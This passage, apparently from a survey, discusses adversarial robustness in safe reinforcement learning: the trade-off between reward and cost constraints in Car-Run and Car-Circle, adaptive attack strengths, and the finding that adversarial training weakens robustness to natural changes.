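A critic predicts the return for 40 attack strengths, and the program finds the largest one that preserves the required share. It usually applies an attack no stronger than that, but occasionally applies a stronger one. Schott and colleagues took a trained HalfCheetah policy and continued training it under such attacks on its observations. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The resulting policy earned more reward, both under attack and without one, than policies trained with randomly chosen attack strengths. The tests covered only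 one robot with three training seeds and did not include changed dynamics.

The parameter α also determines approximately how much nominal return the agent will give up to improve its worst-case return. The agent switches to a safer action if the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1−α) times the loss in nominal return. At α = 0.6, this factor is 1.5, so the agent gives up 10 units of nominal return only if the worst-case return improves by more than 15.

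Both methods protect the reward and have no separate cost constraint, so neither can be applied unchanged to a problem like Car-Run. A 1% tolerance there would require a reward of at least 555. Only the undefended car and the one trained on random noise reach that, and both have costs of about 184 under attack, so the requirement would exclude every policy that stayed within the cost limit. Reward-preserving training also leaves out the strong perturbations in the budget, but the cost limit has to hold for those too.

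A designer could instead put the robust cost constraint first and maximise the nominal reward among the policies that meet it, as in Mankowitz and colleagues' "robust constraint" version of the RCMDP.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

Liu, Kuang and Wang describe a common trade-off between performance in the training environment and robustness, but argue that adjusting the attack strength can ease it. Schott and colleagues similarly argue that attacks of fixed strength are either too destructive or too weak. On this view, much of the lost reward comes from poor training choices. But if the constraint itself excludes the most rewarding policies, better training can't recover their reward.

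The Car-Run results support the first view. A policy regularised with Maximum Cost readings earned a reward of 552, only 1.6% less than the undefended policy, and its average cost stayed at or below 3.28 under all five attacks. Adversarial training lost 10% of the reward in the same task, but kept the cost under attack close to zero, which was safer than the limit required. If those five attacks are close to the worst case, the comparison suggests that most of the 10% loss was avoidable.

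The Car-Circle results are less encouraging. Five of the seven training methods, including undefended training, produced policies that earned at least 420 without an attack, but all five had an average cost of at least 89 under some attack. The two adversarially trained policies had much lower costs but earned only about 270. No method produced a policy in between, so the experiment can't show whether a car could earn, say, 350 and stay within the cost limit.

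Small reward losses are also easier to achieve in the other studies because safety and reward rarely conflict in their tasks. In the lava grids, stepping into lava ends the run with no reward, so the agent must avoid lava to earn the reward. In the Run and Circle tasks, the agent can earn more reward by breaking the limit. A method that adds robustness with almost no loss of reward in a lava grid may therefore still reduce reward substantially in Car-Circle.

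Some of the lost reward comes from a badly chosen penalty weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* turns the robustness requirement into a constraint and adjusts its weight together with the policy, whereas earlier methods kept the weight fixed. Two of its three new algorithms had the best robust performance across the environments tested. Adjusting the weight can keep the policy from losing more reward than the constraint requires, but it can't make an infeasible policy feasible.

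### Losing robustness to natural changes

Adversarial training may also reduce robustness to changes that no adversary designed. Korkmaz (2024), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, reports that ordinary policies withstood "natural attacks" better than adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained policies also generalised less well, and attackers could still defeat them without access to the policies' internals.

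One possible explanation is that the perturbation ball contains few natural changes. A cloud may darken every pixel in a camera image by 20 brightness levels, while the adversary in training may have been limited to changes of one or two. A policy trained against that adversary has not been trained on the darker image, and it may have learned to ignore features that it needs there.

Korkmaz's result concerns policies that act on high-dimensional observations, and it may not apply to robots with a few accurate sensors. It also doesn't show that every kind of adversarial training harms generalisation. Liu, Kuang and Wang tested their adaptive method on four simulated robots, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction, and the method did better overall than training without an adversary. Their adversary altered the robot's actions, which affects its motion much as a change in physics does.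 These tests measured only reward, so they don't show whether a policy with a cost limit would have stayed within that limit.
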